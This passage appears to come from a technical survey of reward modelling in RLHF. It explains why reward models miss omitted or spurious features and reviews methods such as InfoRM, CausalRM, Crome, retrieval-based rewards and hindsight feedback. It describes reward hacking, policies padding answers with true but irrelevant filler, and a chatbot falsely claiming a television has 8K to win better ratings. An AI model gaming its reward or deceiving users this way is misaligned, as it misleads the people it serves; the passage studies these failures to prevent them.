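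The main experiments also used a fixed set of comparisons. In the original method of Christiano and colleagues, people keep judging new behaviour as the policy changes, so they would soon have seen the spinning arm and ranked it lower. The reward models were also small networks trained from scratch, whereas today's usually start from a language model. Even with continued judging and a pretrained model, comparisons cannot correct a mistake that doesn't affect the reward model's predictions for any of them.

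### A feature that never varies

Suppose a maintenance robot has up to ten hours to divide between repairs and safety checks. If it spends $x$ hours on repairs and $y$ on checks, the true value of its work is

$$V=\log x+\log y,\qquad x+y\le 10.$$

In every training behaviour the robot spends exactly one hour on checks. Since $\log 1=0$, the true value of these behaviours is $\log x$, and a reward model that scores $x$ alone ranks every pair correctly. A policy trained on this score will move time from checks to repairs:

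| Repairs ($x$) | Checks ($y$) | Learned score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | 9.9999 | −6.91 |

Until the robot has used all ten hours, the true value rises with the score. After that, every gain in the score lowers the true value, which falls without limit as $y$ approaches zero. The best division is five hours each, which gives a true value of 3.22.

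More comparisons of the same kind or better information about the gaps would not help. A model that scored $\log x$ would reproduce the true gaps in the training data exactly, and maximising it would also drive $y$ to zero. A single comparison in which the better option has the lower $x$ would reveal the error. For example, an evaluator would prefer eight hours of repairs and two of checks, which are worth 2.77, to nine hours of repairs and one of checks.

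Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. Their model has $L$ attributes that a person cares about, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so once they are used up, more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy reward depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes. Their first theorem shows that if optimising the proxy settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and so increase the proxy.

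Leaving out $y$ does not always do harm. If the true value were $x+y$, ten hours of repairs would be as good as any other way of filling the ten hours. By the second theorem, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough, and, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set. The maintenance robot meets the second condition if we take $\log x$ and $\log y$ as the two attributes.

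The theorems assume that the proxy stays fixed and that optimisation continues to the end. A KL penalty or early stopping could limit optimisation enough that the robot keeps its safety checks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who keeps updating the proxy can gain from the system's work. If nobody updates the reward model, their result shows that it is dangerous to omit features that compete with the scored features for resources and whose loss nothing else can make up for.

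### Keeping only what predicts the preference

Several methods try to stop a reward model from using irrelevant features without anyone having to list them. InfoRM, from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, makes the model compress its input. Let $X$ be the answers, $Y$ the evaluator's preference, and $S$ the internal representation from which the model computes its scores. InfoRM maximises

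$$I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S\mid Y).$$

The mutual information $I(S;Y)$ measures how much information the representation contains about the preference. The second term measures how much else it retains about the answers, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for retaining it. This kind of representation is called an information bottleneck.

Neither term is easy to compute, so Miao and colleagues train on an approximation:

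$$\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)-\beta\,(D_w+D_l).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. The network adds random noise to each representation before scoring it, and the penalties $D_w$ and $D_l$ measure how far the two noisy representations are from pure noise. Every detail that survives the noise increases this penalty, so the network should keep only details that help to predict the preference.

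GPT-4 compared answers from policies trained with InfoRM to answers from policies trained with an ordinary reward model. With Mistral-7B as the language model, the InfoRM policy won 75.5 percent of the comparisons on helpfulness questions and lost 8.6 percent. Its advantage was less consistent when the ordinary reward model was combined with the usual KL penalty. Against that baseline, the InfoRM policy with Qwen2.5-7B still won clearly on helpfulness, but on harmlessness it won 29.7 percent and lost 37.8 percent.

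The compressed representation also helped detect reward hacking. In it, answers that GPT-4 had flagged as hacked lay far from the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues used this distance as a warning signal and, in another method, as a penalty during training.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with a method called CausalRM. The reward model splits its representation into a part meant for the causes of the preference and a part for everything else, such as length or flattery. Only the first part feeds into the score. A second scoring network is trained to predict the preference from the other part, while the representation is adjusted to make that prediction fail. The two parts together must also be able to reconstruct the original representation, which keeps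 the reward model from discarding information.

CausalRM ranked 70.1 percent of maths answers correctly, compared with 67.9 percent for an ordinary reward model, and 85.6 against 83.0 percent on maths benchmarks unlike the training data. The difference was larger after reinforcement learning, when Yang and colleagues measured how often each policy got the right final answer:

| Reward model | Similar problems | Other benchmarks |
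|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM's ranking accuracy, at 66.1 and 82.5 percent, was almost as high as the ordinary model's, yet training with it made the policy much worse. The predicted reward diverged sharply from the share of correct answers, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. A rival group ran the test and may not have found the best settings for InfoRM. Even so, the result is strong evidence that compression does not reliably remove the features that a policy can exploit.

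### What compression can discard

The objective itself suggests why. Suppose annotators always prefer the correct one of two solutions, and that correct solutions in their data tend to be longer, so that the longer one wins 80 percent of the time. The network can recognise correctness only imperfectly, and the solution that looks correct to it wins 70 percent of the time. If each signal is a single yes-or-no feature, and the two make their errors independently, the terms of the InfoRM objective have these values in bits:

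| Features kept | $I(S;Y)$ | $I(X;S\mid Y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.278 | 0.722 |
| Apparent correctness | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Both | 0.355 | 1.603 |

When $\beta$ is below about 0.09, the best representation keeps both features. Between about 0.09 and 0.39, compression removes correctness, which causes the preference, and leaves length, which only correlates with it. No value of $\beta$ makes it best to keep correctness alone, because length predicts the preference better and carries less extra information.

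The boxes and the maintenance robot are harder still. With the boxes, redness and size predict the woman's choices equally well, so nothing in the objective favours size. With the robot, the hours of safety checks never vary, so representing them adds nothing to either term, and the network doesn't learn how to score them from training.

Splitting the representation does not remove this difficulty. CausalRM's training treats whatever predicts the preference as causal, so by that standard a reliable correlate belongs in the causal part. Still, one experiment by Yang and colleagues went better than this reasoning suggests. They added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of preferred answers and 20 percent of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one about 94 percent of the time. On test pairs where the phrase was equally common in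 both kinds of answer, the ordinary model was 11.4 points less accurate than a version trained on clean data. InfoRM lost 4.0 points and CausalRM 1.7. The methods evidently help against some correlates in practice, but the training objective rewards using the phrase, so it does not guarantee that they will help against others.

### Adding what the comparisons lack

If the data never separate a cause from its correlates, one solution is to create data that do. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) presents Crome, a method that uses a language model for this. The language model first lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse on one attribute while changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewritten answer form a new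 comparison with a known winner. For the maintenance robot, such a pair might be six hours of repairs with two hours of checks and six hours of repairs with one hour of checks.

Rewriting can introduce new correlates, since a more accurate answer may also be longer. Srivastava and colleagues therefore take pairs of answers, attach them to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Neither answer is of any use for the new question, so their remaining differences should not affect the score. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

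$$-\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\right],$$

which is smallest when $\Delta=0$.

A nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two answers directly averaged 87.8 percent accuracy on RewardBench when trained with Crome. An ordinary model scored 81.2 percent, and one trained with an earlier method of adding artificial comparisons scored 82.5. Most of the gain over the earlier method came from questions about safety and reasoning. Crome also did better on most reworded inputs. But the Bradley-Terry version that Srivastava and colleagues trained was less accurate than the earlier method on the hardest chat questions, scoring 65.8 percent compared with 69.2.

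Crome also outperformed the ordinary model in best-of-N selection. When each model chose from 32 candidate answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8 percent of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9 percent, with ties in the rest. Best-of-N selection is a demanding test because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include an answer with some rare misleading feature.

The method depends on the language model naming the right attributes. If it never mentions safety checks, the new comparisons will not vary them. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker language model naming the attributes, and accuracy on RewardBench was still 85.2 percent. This suggests that the attributes that matter on common benchmarks are easy to name, but it is weaker evidence about unusual tasks.

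Hwang and colleagues get the missing information by asking evaluators to give a reason for each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space in which the reward model represents behaviour. Training then splits each representation into a component along that direction and a component at right angles to it, and makes the first component account for the preference. The stated reason separates size from colour even if no comparison does. The method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as competing methods when the conditions changed, for example when the colours of the boxes were swapped. Because the same reason can apply to several tasks, the method also doubled the performance of policies on tasks for which the reward model had no comparisons. The method assumes that evaluators know the reasons for their preferences and mention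 the part that matters.

### Looking for unstable features

Developers can inspect an existing reward model for features it should not be using. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) does this with sparse autoencoders. It takes pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly and rewords them without changing their meaning until the model reverses its ranking. A feature counts as unstable if this rewording, on average, greatly changes the difference between the two answers on that feature.

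The shift is hard to detect in the network's raw activity. For one reward model with eight billion parameters, a classifier using the raw activity told reversed paraphrases from the original pairs with 50.9 percent accuracy, hardly better than guessing. The same kind of classifier reached 94.6 percent when it used the sparse autoencoder's features.

Repairing the reward model was harder than diagnosing it. Two methods attempt this without retraining the model. One suppresses the features that the altered wording activates too strongly, and the other learns a correction to the final score from all the features. The learned correction restored the right ranking for 81 percent of pairs in which the researchers had added a misleading phrase, but for only 21 percent of paraphrased pairs. Suppressing features restored 30 percent of the paraphrased pairs, but it also reversed 14 percent of rankings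 that had been correct. The changes caused by an added phrase are concentrated in a few features, whereas a paraphrase changes many features slightly.

This diagnosis detects reliance on wording because the researchers knew that wording should make no difference. It would also detect reliance on redness if someone thought to repaint the boxes. It would miss an omitted feature, such as safety checks, because there is no activity to find.

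### What the base model contributes

When a reward model is built from a language model, the scores that comparisons don't determine depend in large part on pretraining, the stage at which the language model learned from ordinary text.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple way to see what a reward model rewards. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma. This ranks every possible one-token answer, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which ones might be revealing.

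Two reward models from the same developer ranked words quite differently. The one based on Gemma put forms of "love" at the top, and the one based on Llama put "freedom" first. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including neutral ones. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words occur mostly in rejected answers in the training data, and that the models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves. That would be a spurious feature like redness, but it could affect how an assistant talks about people.

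*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the difference between love and freedom was part of a pattern. It applied the same method to ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. It used psychologists' lists of words for agency (individual achievement) and communion (relationships with others). When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a medium-sized effect.

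The language models already showed the same split before they were trained as reward models. Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words, both after instruction training and after pretraining alone. The same pattern held for "freedom" and "love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) and Gemma models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size.

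To find out how much preference data it takes to remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma. They used the same comparisons and settings for both, so any remaining difference had to come from the base model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the difference, and about 100,000 comparisons largely removed it.

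That figure does not apply to other models. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen language models still differed from those based on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap between Llama and Gemma also remained in two publicly available reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developer used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

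The experiments are limited because they rely mainly on one-word answers and because the models the researchers trained themselves had only two or three billion parameters. Neither family is obviously wrong, since people also disagree about love and freedom. But if the same comparisons produce different scores, the scores reflect more than the evaluators' preferences.

Inheritance can also be useful. A language model is trained on text that says safety checks matter, so a reward model built from it may favour them even if the responses in each of its training comparisons never differed in that respect. Whether it does depends on the base model and on how much of the base model's knowledge survives training, and ranking accuracy on similar data will not show this. All ten models in the 2026 study had done well on RewardBench, so a developer who chose one by its score there would not have learned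 which values it had inherited.

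## Knowing the facts needed to judge an answer

A reward model needs accurate dosing information to rank two replies that give different maximum doses of a medicine, and it may have to do the calculation in a maths problem to rank two solutions that end in different numbers.

At least some of the facts that a reward model inherits from its language model affect its scores. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a reward model, based on the language model Qwen3-32B, that also scores unfinished answers. For a question about the capital of Italy, it gave its highest score to "Rome". For "It is Rome", the score fell at first, then rose sharply when the name appeared. Adding that Rome is also called the City of Love lowered the score. This was an easy question, though, and the evidence from mathematics is more mixed.

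### Marking a solution without its question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models for mathematics depend on the problem when they score a solution. These models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, either by judging it as a whole (outcome models) or by scoring each step (process models). The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each problem and scored them again after altering the input. Removing the question changed the scores least. Attaching a question from another problem changed them more, and putting random numbers into the original question changed them most, especially on a set of school-level word problems.

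The researchers then had reward models choose the best of 8 or 16 solutions. The table shows the percentage of chosen solutions that were correct, averaged over four sets of problems.

| Reward model | No selection | Question intact | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B (best of 16) | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork process model, 7B (best of 16) | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
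| Llama outcome model, 8B (best of 8) | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama process model, 8B (best of 8) | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

(They did not repeat this test with changed numbers.)

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent, not whether it correctly answers the question. Their best evidence is in the third column of results, where reward models that weren't shown the question still achieved 71 to 93 percent of the original improvement from selection. Suppose a problem asks how many of 12 apples remain after someone eats 5. Anyone can see that the solution "12 − 5 = 8" is wrong without reading the question. The arithmetic in "15 − 5 = 10" is correct, but it starts with the wrong number of apples, which you can only tell by reading the question. If most wrong solutions resemble the first, a reward model can select solutions quite well by checking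 coherence alone.

The other results fit this conclusion less well. Changing the numbers in a question usually makes a correct solution wrong, so a reward model that checked correctness should also have changed its score a lot. When the question comes from another problem, none of the candidates is correct. The reward models evidently do compare the question with the solution.

There is less evidence that reward models work out the answer themselves. Deleting every step and leaving only the final answer changed the scores more than deleting the question or half the steps. A grader who had solved the problem could mark the final answer just as easily without the steps. But these models were trained on full solutions, so the unfamiliar format may have caused some of the change.

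The reward models in this study date from 2024. A more recent test, *Poolwise* (2026), scored responses under their own prompts and under other prompts. Responses scored highest under their own prompts in 94 to 97 percent of cases. This advantage mostly disappeared when a fixed reply replaced the response, so it came mostly from the match between prompt and response. However, recognising that an answer fits the question is much easier than recognising that it is true.

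### Fetching the evidence

A reward model that has never learned the correct dose could look it up. OpenReward, which Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) present in *OPENREWARD*, does this when judging long answers on factual subjects. It receives a question and two answers and reasons in writing about which is better. When it needs evidence, it writes a search query for Wikipedia, a collection of scientific papers or a medical database. The results go into its input, and it continues reasoning, searching again if necessary, before choosing one of the answers.

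The model learns to use search tools in its judgements through reinforcement learning. It judges each pair five times, and training favours the attempts that score above the average of the five. A correct verdict scores 1 point, plus a bonus weighted at one half for using suitable search tools. A wrong verdict scores nothing, however good the searches were. When the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts, the model largely stopped searching and guessed. It searched far too much when they gave the search bonus even after wrong verdicts.

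The 27,000 training pairs needed no human annotators. A language model wrote a question based on a document and then answered it twice, once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document counted as the better one.

On 2,000 new pairs made in the same way, a seven-billion-parameter version of OpenReward averaged 91.3 percent accuracy. RM-R1, a reward model of the same size that reasons without searching, scored 54.2 percent, little better than guessing. Search alone helped general-purpose models much less, raising GPT-4o from 54.1 to 62.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 from 58.3 to 63.2 percent.

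Search probably doesn't explain the whole difference between OpenReward and RM-R1. After training on the same pairs, RM-R1 reached 68.0 percent, still without searching. Some of what distinguishes the answers must therefore be visible in the text. In one sample pair, an answer begins with a remark that the information provided does not cover the topic, which could easily distinguish it from the other answer. OpenReward may have learned such clues too. On two existing benchmarks made by other researchers, OpenReward averaged 78.5 percent and RM-R1 70.5, a lead of 8 points instead of 37. Another reward model that doesn't search, trained on about 15 times as many comparisons as OpenReward, scored 78.1.

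In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) score individual answers during reinforcement learning using retrieved evidence instead of a trained reward model. Before training, they search the web for each prompt and store up to ten pages. During training, the policy writes an answer, and a retrieval program finds the eight stored passages that match it best. A language model then checks whether the answer contradicts the passages. The score is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any, so an answer with one wrong date gets the same score as an invented life story.

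They compared this binary reward with two others. One was a language model's rating of an answer's overall quality, made without searching. The other, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims and measures the share that search results support. The last column below is the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

| Reward used in training | Incorrect claims in long answers | Incorrect short answers | AlpacaEval |
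|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Quality rating, no search | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The quality rating and the binary reward use different criteria as well as different evidence, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of search. But the rating did give little weight to facts. When the researchers corrected an error in one answer, its score barely rose.

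The policy trained on the binary reward improved mainly by leaving out claims it was likely to get wrong. Its biographies of real people averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.6 compared with 8.8). It declined to answer 55 percent of one set of short questions. When the researchers required an answer, it was right about as often as before.

A score of 1 or 0 cannot rank two answers that are both free of contradictions, so "I don't know" scores as well as a complete and correct explanation. The preference for useful answers has to come from the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a starting model that was already helpful. With a weak penalty, the policy wrote very short answers that avoided errors but contained little information.

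### True claims that do not answer the question

A reward could instead favour informative answers by counting their true claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use the formula

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,b,$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ the number that search results support. The value of $b$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weight of detail and of this preference.

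The researchers included the last term because of answers like one from an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes was, their model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Training on the first term alone raised the share of supported claims from 45.0 to 69.7 percent, but a judge preferred the new answers to the starting model's only 43.5 percent of the time. Adding the term for detail raised the share of supported claims to 74.5 percent but lowered this win rate to 36.9 percent. Training on the first and last terms produced 68.1 percent supported claims and a 54.4 percent win rate.

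Amatya, Setty and colleagues independently reproduced this method and four others in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), and found that the reward still favours irrelevant facts. They define filler as claims that are true but do not address the prompt. The average reward for a biography rose with the number of filler claims in it. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, one model said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do, and the first term of the formula gave this answer 0.93.

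The published method's weights, $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=0.1$, make such results likely. If an answer makes ten claims about the right person, search supports eight of them, and the judge prefers the answer, it scores $8/11+0.1=0.83$. An answer with thirty supported claims about something else scores $30/31=0.97$ even if the judge rejects it.

The reproduction shows what the reward scores highly, but it doesn't show that training on the reward produced more filler. About 36 percent of this method's biographies contained filler, at the low end of the range for the methods that wrote long answers. Amatya and colleagues also trained for only 400 steps, roughly a tenth of the original training, and the average reward hardly changed. The falling win rates that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues themselves reported are stronger evidence that policies exploit this weakness.

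Counting only the share of supported claims has the opposite fault, because it can favour very short answers. Another of the five methods, FAITH, produced biographies about three words long. They had the highest share of supported claims of any method, 37 percent, against 35 percent for the untrained model.

Even the factual part of the ranking depends on how the checker treats missing evidence. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore's verdict was correct for 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. A rule that requires support will therefore penalise many true claims for which the search found nothing. The binary reward avoids this by checking only for contradictions, but it misses invented details that no page mentions.

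### Storing a fact, having access to it and using it

A reward model can "know" the correct dose in three senses. It stores the fact if it gives the right figure when asked. It has access to the fact if the figure, whether recalled or found by a search, is in its input or written reasoning while it judges. It uses the fact if changing only the dose in an answer from right to wrong lowers the score. Only using the fact affects the ranking, and several models have now been found to judge wrongly despite having the knowledge.

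Generative reward models write an analysis before giving a verdict. *S2J* (2025) had such models solve problems and judge other answers to the same problems. They misjudged answers to 14 to 37 percent of the problems they could solve. Training them to solve and judge together narrowed the gap between the two abilities, which suggests that the models already had much of the knowledge they needed but did not use it when judging.

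*RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes language models that graded students' mathematics too generously. In two of its examples, the model named the student's main error and still gave too high a mark, so ignorance of the error doesn't explain those marks. Two examples can't show how common this is.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how well language models judge answers when given the answer key. They gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. Then they replaced the reference with a wrong answer. The task still required no outside knowledge, but on a set of science questions GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent. Half the candidates matched the new reference, so rejecting every candidate would have scored 50 percent. The models had most trouble accepting a candidate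 that agreed with a reference they believed to be false. When the new reference matched a model's own belief, its accuracy hardly fell.

Trusting memory over the reference would stop a reward model from accepting a search result that corrects outdated knowledge, although it led the judges to the truth here because the replaced references were false. Reasoning before the verdict helped more than model size, which did not reliably improve accuracy. With wrong references, reasoning raised one Qwen model's accuracy from 49.3 to 85.2 percent, and GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent. The failure is therefore avoidable, at least on simple questions.

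Knowledge can also get lost in the last step, when a judgement becomes a score. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small language models to answer short questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if a judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. With an ordinary threshold, the judge accepted many wrong answers and the models never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98 percent likely to be correct.

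The judge gave "Rome" a 96 percent chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic. This was below the 98 percent cutoff, so the answer earned 0, less than "I don't know". Using the probability itself as the reward would have ranked the two correctly. The judge also rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. When a model trained on its verdicts was tested on questions it had never seen, it refused to name 98 percent of the former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model got 94 percent of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten most of them.

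The same experiments show a limit to how much a reward model's knowledge can help the policy. Giving graders the correct answers led to only about one more correct answer per hundred new questions. Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own earlier answers, with no judge or answer key, worked about as well as training with the key, so the grader needed hardly any knowledge for the model to learn when to abstain. Best-of-N selection is different because the reward model scores each candidate answer to a new question and can apply its knowledge then.

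## Predicting what an action will lead to

A reward model can judge an answer about a drug dose if it knows the right dose, but other behaviours must be judged by their effects. Shopping advice is good if the buyer ends up with something suitable, and a click or a robot's movement is good if it brings the task closer to completion. Two such behaviours can look equally good at first but have very different results, so ranking them correctly requires predicting what each will lead to.

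### Rating advice before and after the purchase

A shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is rating her forecast of how the purchase will go. *RLHS* points out that the chatbot has just influenced that forecast. Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. If the chatbot tells her so, she buys nothing, but if it falsely says that the first television has 8K, she buys that one. Suppose also that a suitable purchase at the best price is worth 1 to her, no purchase 0 and an unsuitable purchase −1. The lie leads her to expect 1, but she gets −1, so she prefers the lie if asked before delivery and the honest answer if asked afterwards.

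Let $z$ be her state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ the utility she can expect from what she then does. The two kinds of feedback estimate different averages:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\left[U(s,z)\right].$$

Here $b$ is her belief about the world and $P$ is a world model's belief. A chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by leading her to act better. It can also raise the foresight value by making her belief more optimistic, so training on immediate ratings rewards that too. The argument requires $P$ to be independent of what the chatbot said. Developers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's input.

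*RLHS* also proves a bound on how much the evaluator can miss. If she sees $N$ further steps of results, the steps she has not seen can change the difference in return between two behaviours by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, that comes to 9 for no further steps, 1.1 for 20 and 0.05 for 50. The theorem assumes that she sees what really happens, so its guarantee covers simulated results only if the simulator is accurate.

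In the experiments, chatbots advised simulated customers on products, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could read a table of features and prices for three options, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, predicted the outcome and chose the better of two conversations, either straight after the customer's decision or after seeing the simulated outcome. The researchers trained each chatbot on 10,000 such choices. They scored a suitable purchase as the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the score.

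Two hundred people then each shopped with one of two trained chatbots and rated it after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
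| People: first rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People initially rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The simulator did not have to be very good. When the seven-billion-parameter model behind the chatbot also predicted the outcomes, true utility for simulated customers was still 0.12.

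The hidden fact in these experiments, such as a television's resolution, was already fixed when the chatbot spoke, so hindsight corrected a mistaken belief about the present as much as it corrected a forecast. Advice whose results depend on a long chain of events would be a harder test, and *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough for such cases.

The experiments used the simulated outcomes only to choose the better conversation in each comparison. The people in the study used chatbots trained by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model. These chatbots never received the outcomes as input, but they could still learn to give good advice because they had the product table. A reward model that read the conversation without the table could not reliably tell a true claim about resolution from a false one,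 however good its labels were.

### Training a world model to tell outcomes apart

A web agent can't always try an action to see what happens, because a click may place an order. Instead, it can list several possible actions, predict the result of each, and let a ranker choose. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* tests what those predictions need to contain.

Most earlier web world models learn to predict the next page in a fixed format. WebDreamer writes a short summary of the change, and WebWorld writes an accessibility tree, a text outline of everything on the page. In one example, the agent opens a drop-down list of forums before writing a post. WebDreamer predicted that the site would submit the post, which would take a different click. WebWorld began by listing the page's links and menus, which the action leaves unchanged. The new model predicted in one sentence that the list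 would open and show the available forums.

The researchers trained the new model, which has eight billion parameters, by a method they call predicted-state matching. The world model receives the task, the history, the current page and one possible action, and writes a description $\hat z$ of what will follow. A second language model, the judge, then receives this description and two real pages in random order. One page, $s_a$, is the true result of the action. The other, $s_b$, is the result of a different action taken from the same starting page. The judge has to pick the page that fits the description. It does not see the task, the starting page or the action, so the description alone has to contain enough information to identify the right page. The reward is

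$$R=\mathbf{1}\left[J(\hat z,s_a,s_b)=s_a\right]+0.4\,R_{\text{format}},$$

where $J$ is the judge's choice and $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards the required output format. For each case, the world model writes eight descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

The world model learns only how the actions' results differ, because this reward does not depend on which action is better. The ranker therefore has to supply the preference.

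The method requires data on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which a record of a single browsing session doesn't contain. The researchers combined 2,839 recorded sessions on test websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. Sessions sometimes reached the same page and then continued with different actions. Merging those pages gave 7,730 decision points with known results for several actions. The researchers made 30,920 pairs from these decision points, an average of four each.

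### Three tests of the predictions

The first test repeated the matching task on decision points not used in training. Guessing would score 50 percent. The world model had trained with a Qwen model as its judge, so the researchers also tried two other judges.

| World model | Qwen judge (used in training) | GPT-4o judge | Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebWorld (full page) | 70.2% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
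| WebDreamer (summary) | 74.5% | 76.9% | 76.1% |
| Trained by matching | 80.8% | 81.3% | 79.3% |

The new model's lead over WebDreamer falls from 6.3 points with the Qwen judge to 3.2 with the Llama judge, so some of the gain may come from the model writing in a way that suits the Qwen judge. On shopping pages, WebWorld scored slightly higher than the new model even with the Qwen judge, at 79.0 percent against 77.8.

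The researchers also trained the same base model on the same data to reproduce the full page. It then scored 47.8 percent, no better than guessing, down from 62.9 percent before any training. Learning to write out the page made the model's predictions less useful for telling outcomes apart.

The second test measured whether the predictions help rank actions. Each case in WebPRMBench, a benchmark for web agents, has one preferred action and four rejected ones. The table shows the share of cases in which the ranker put the preferred action above all four.

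| Ranker | No prediction | Full page (WebWorld) | Trained by matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on preferences | 55.8% | 67.6% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not trained further | 42.8% | 51.5% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, not trained further | 26.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% |

The preference-trained ranker had the same preference data in all three conditions, so predictions of consequences added something it had not learned from that data. This is good evidence for the broad view of what a reward model must capture.

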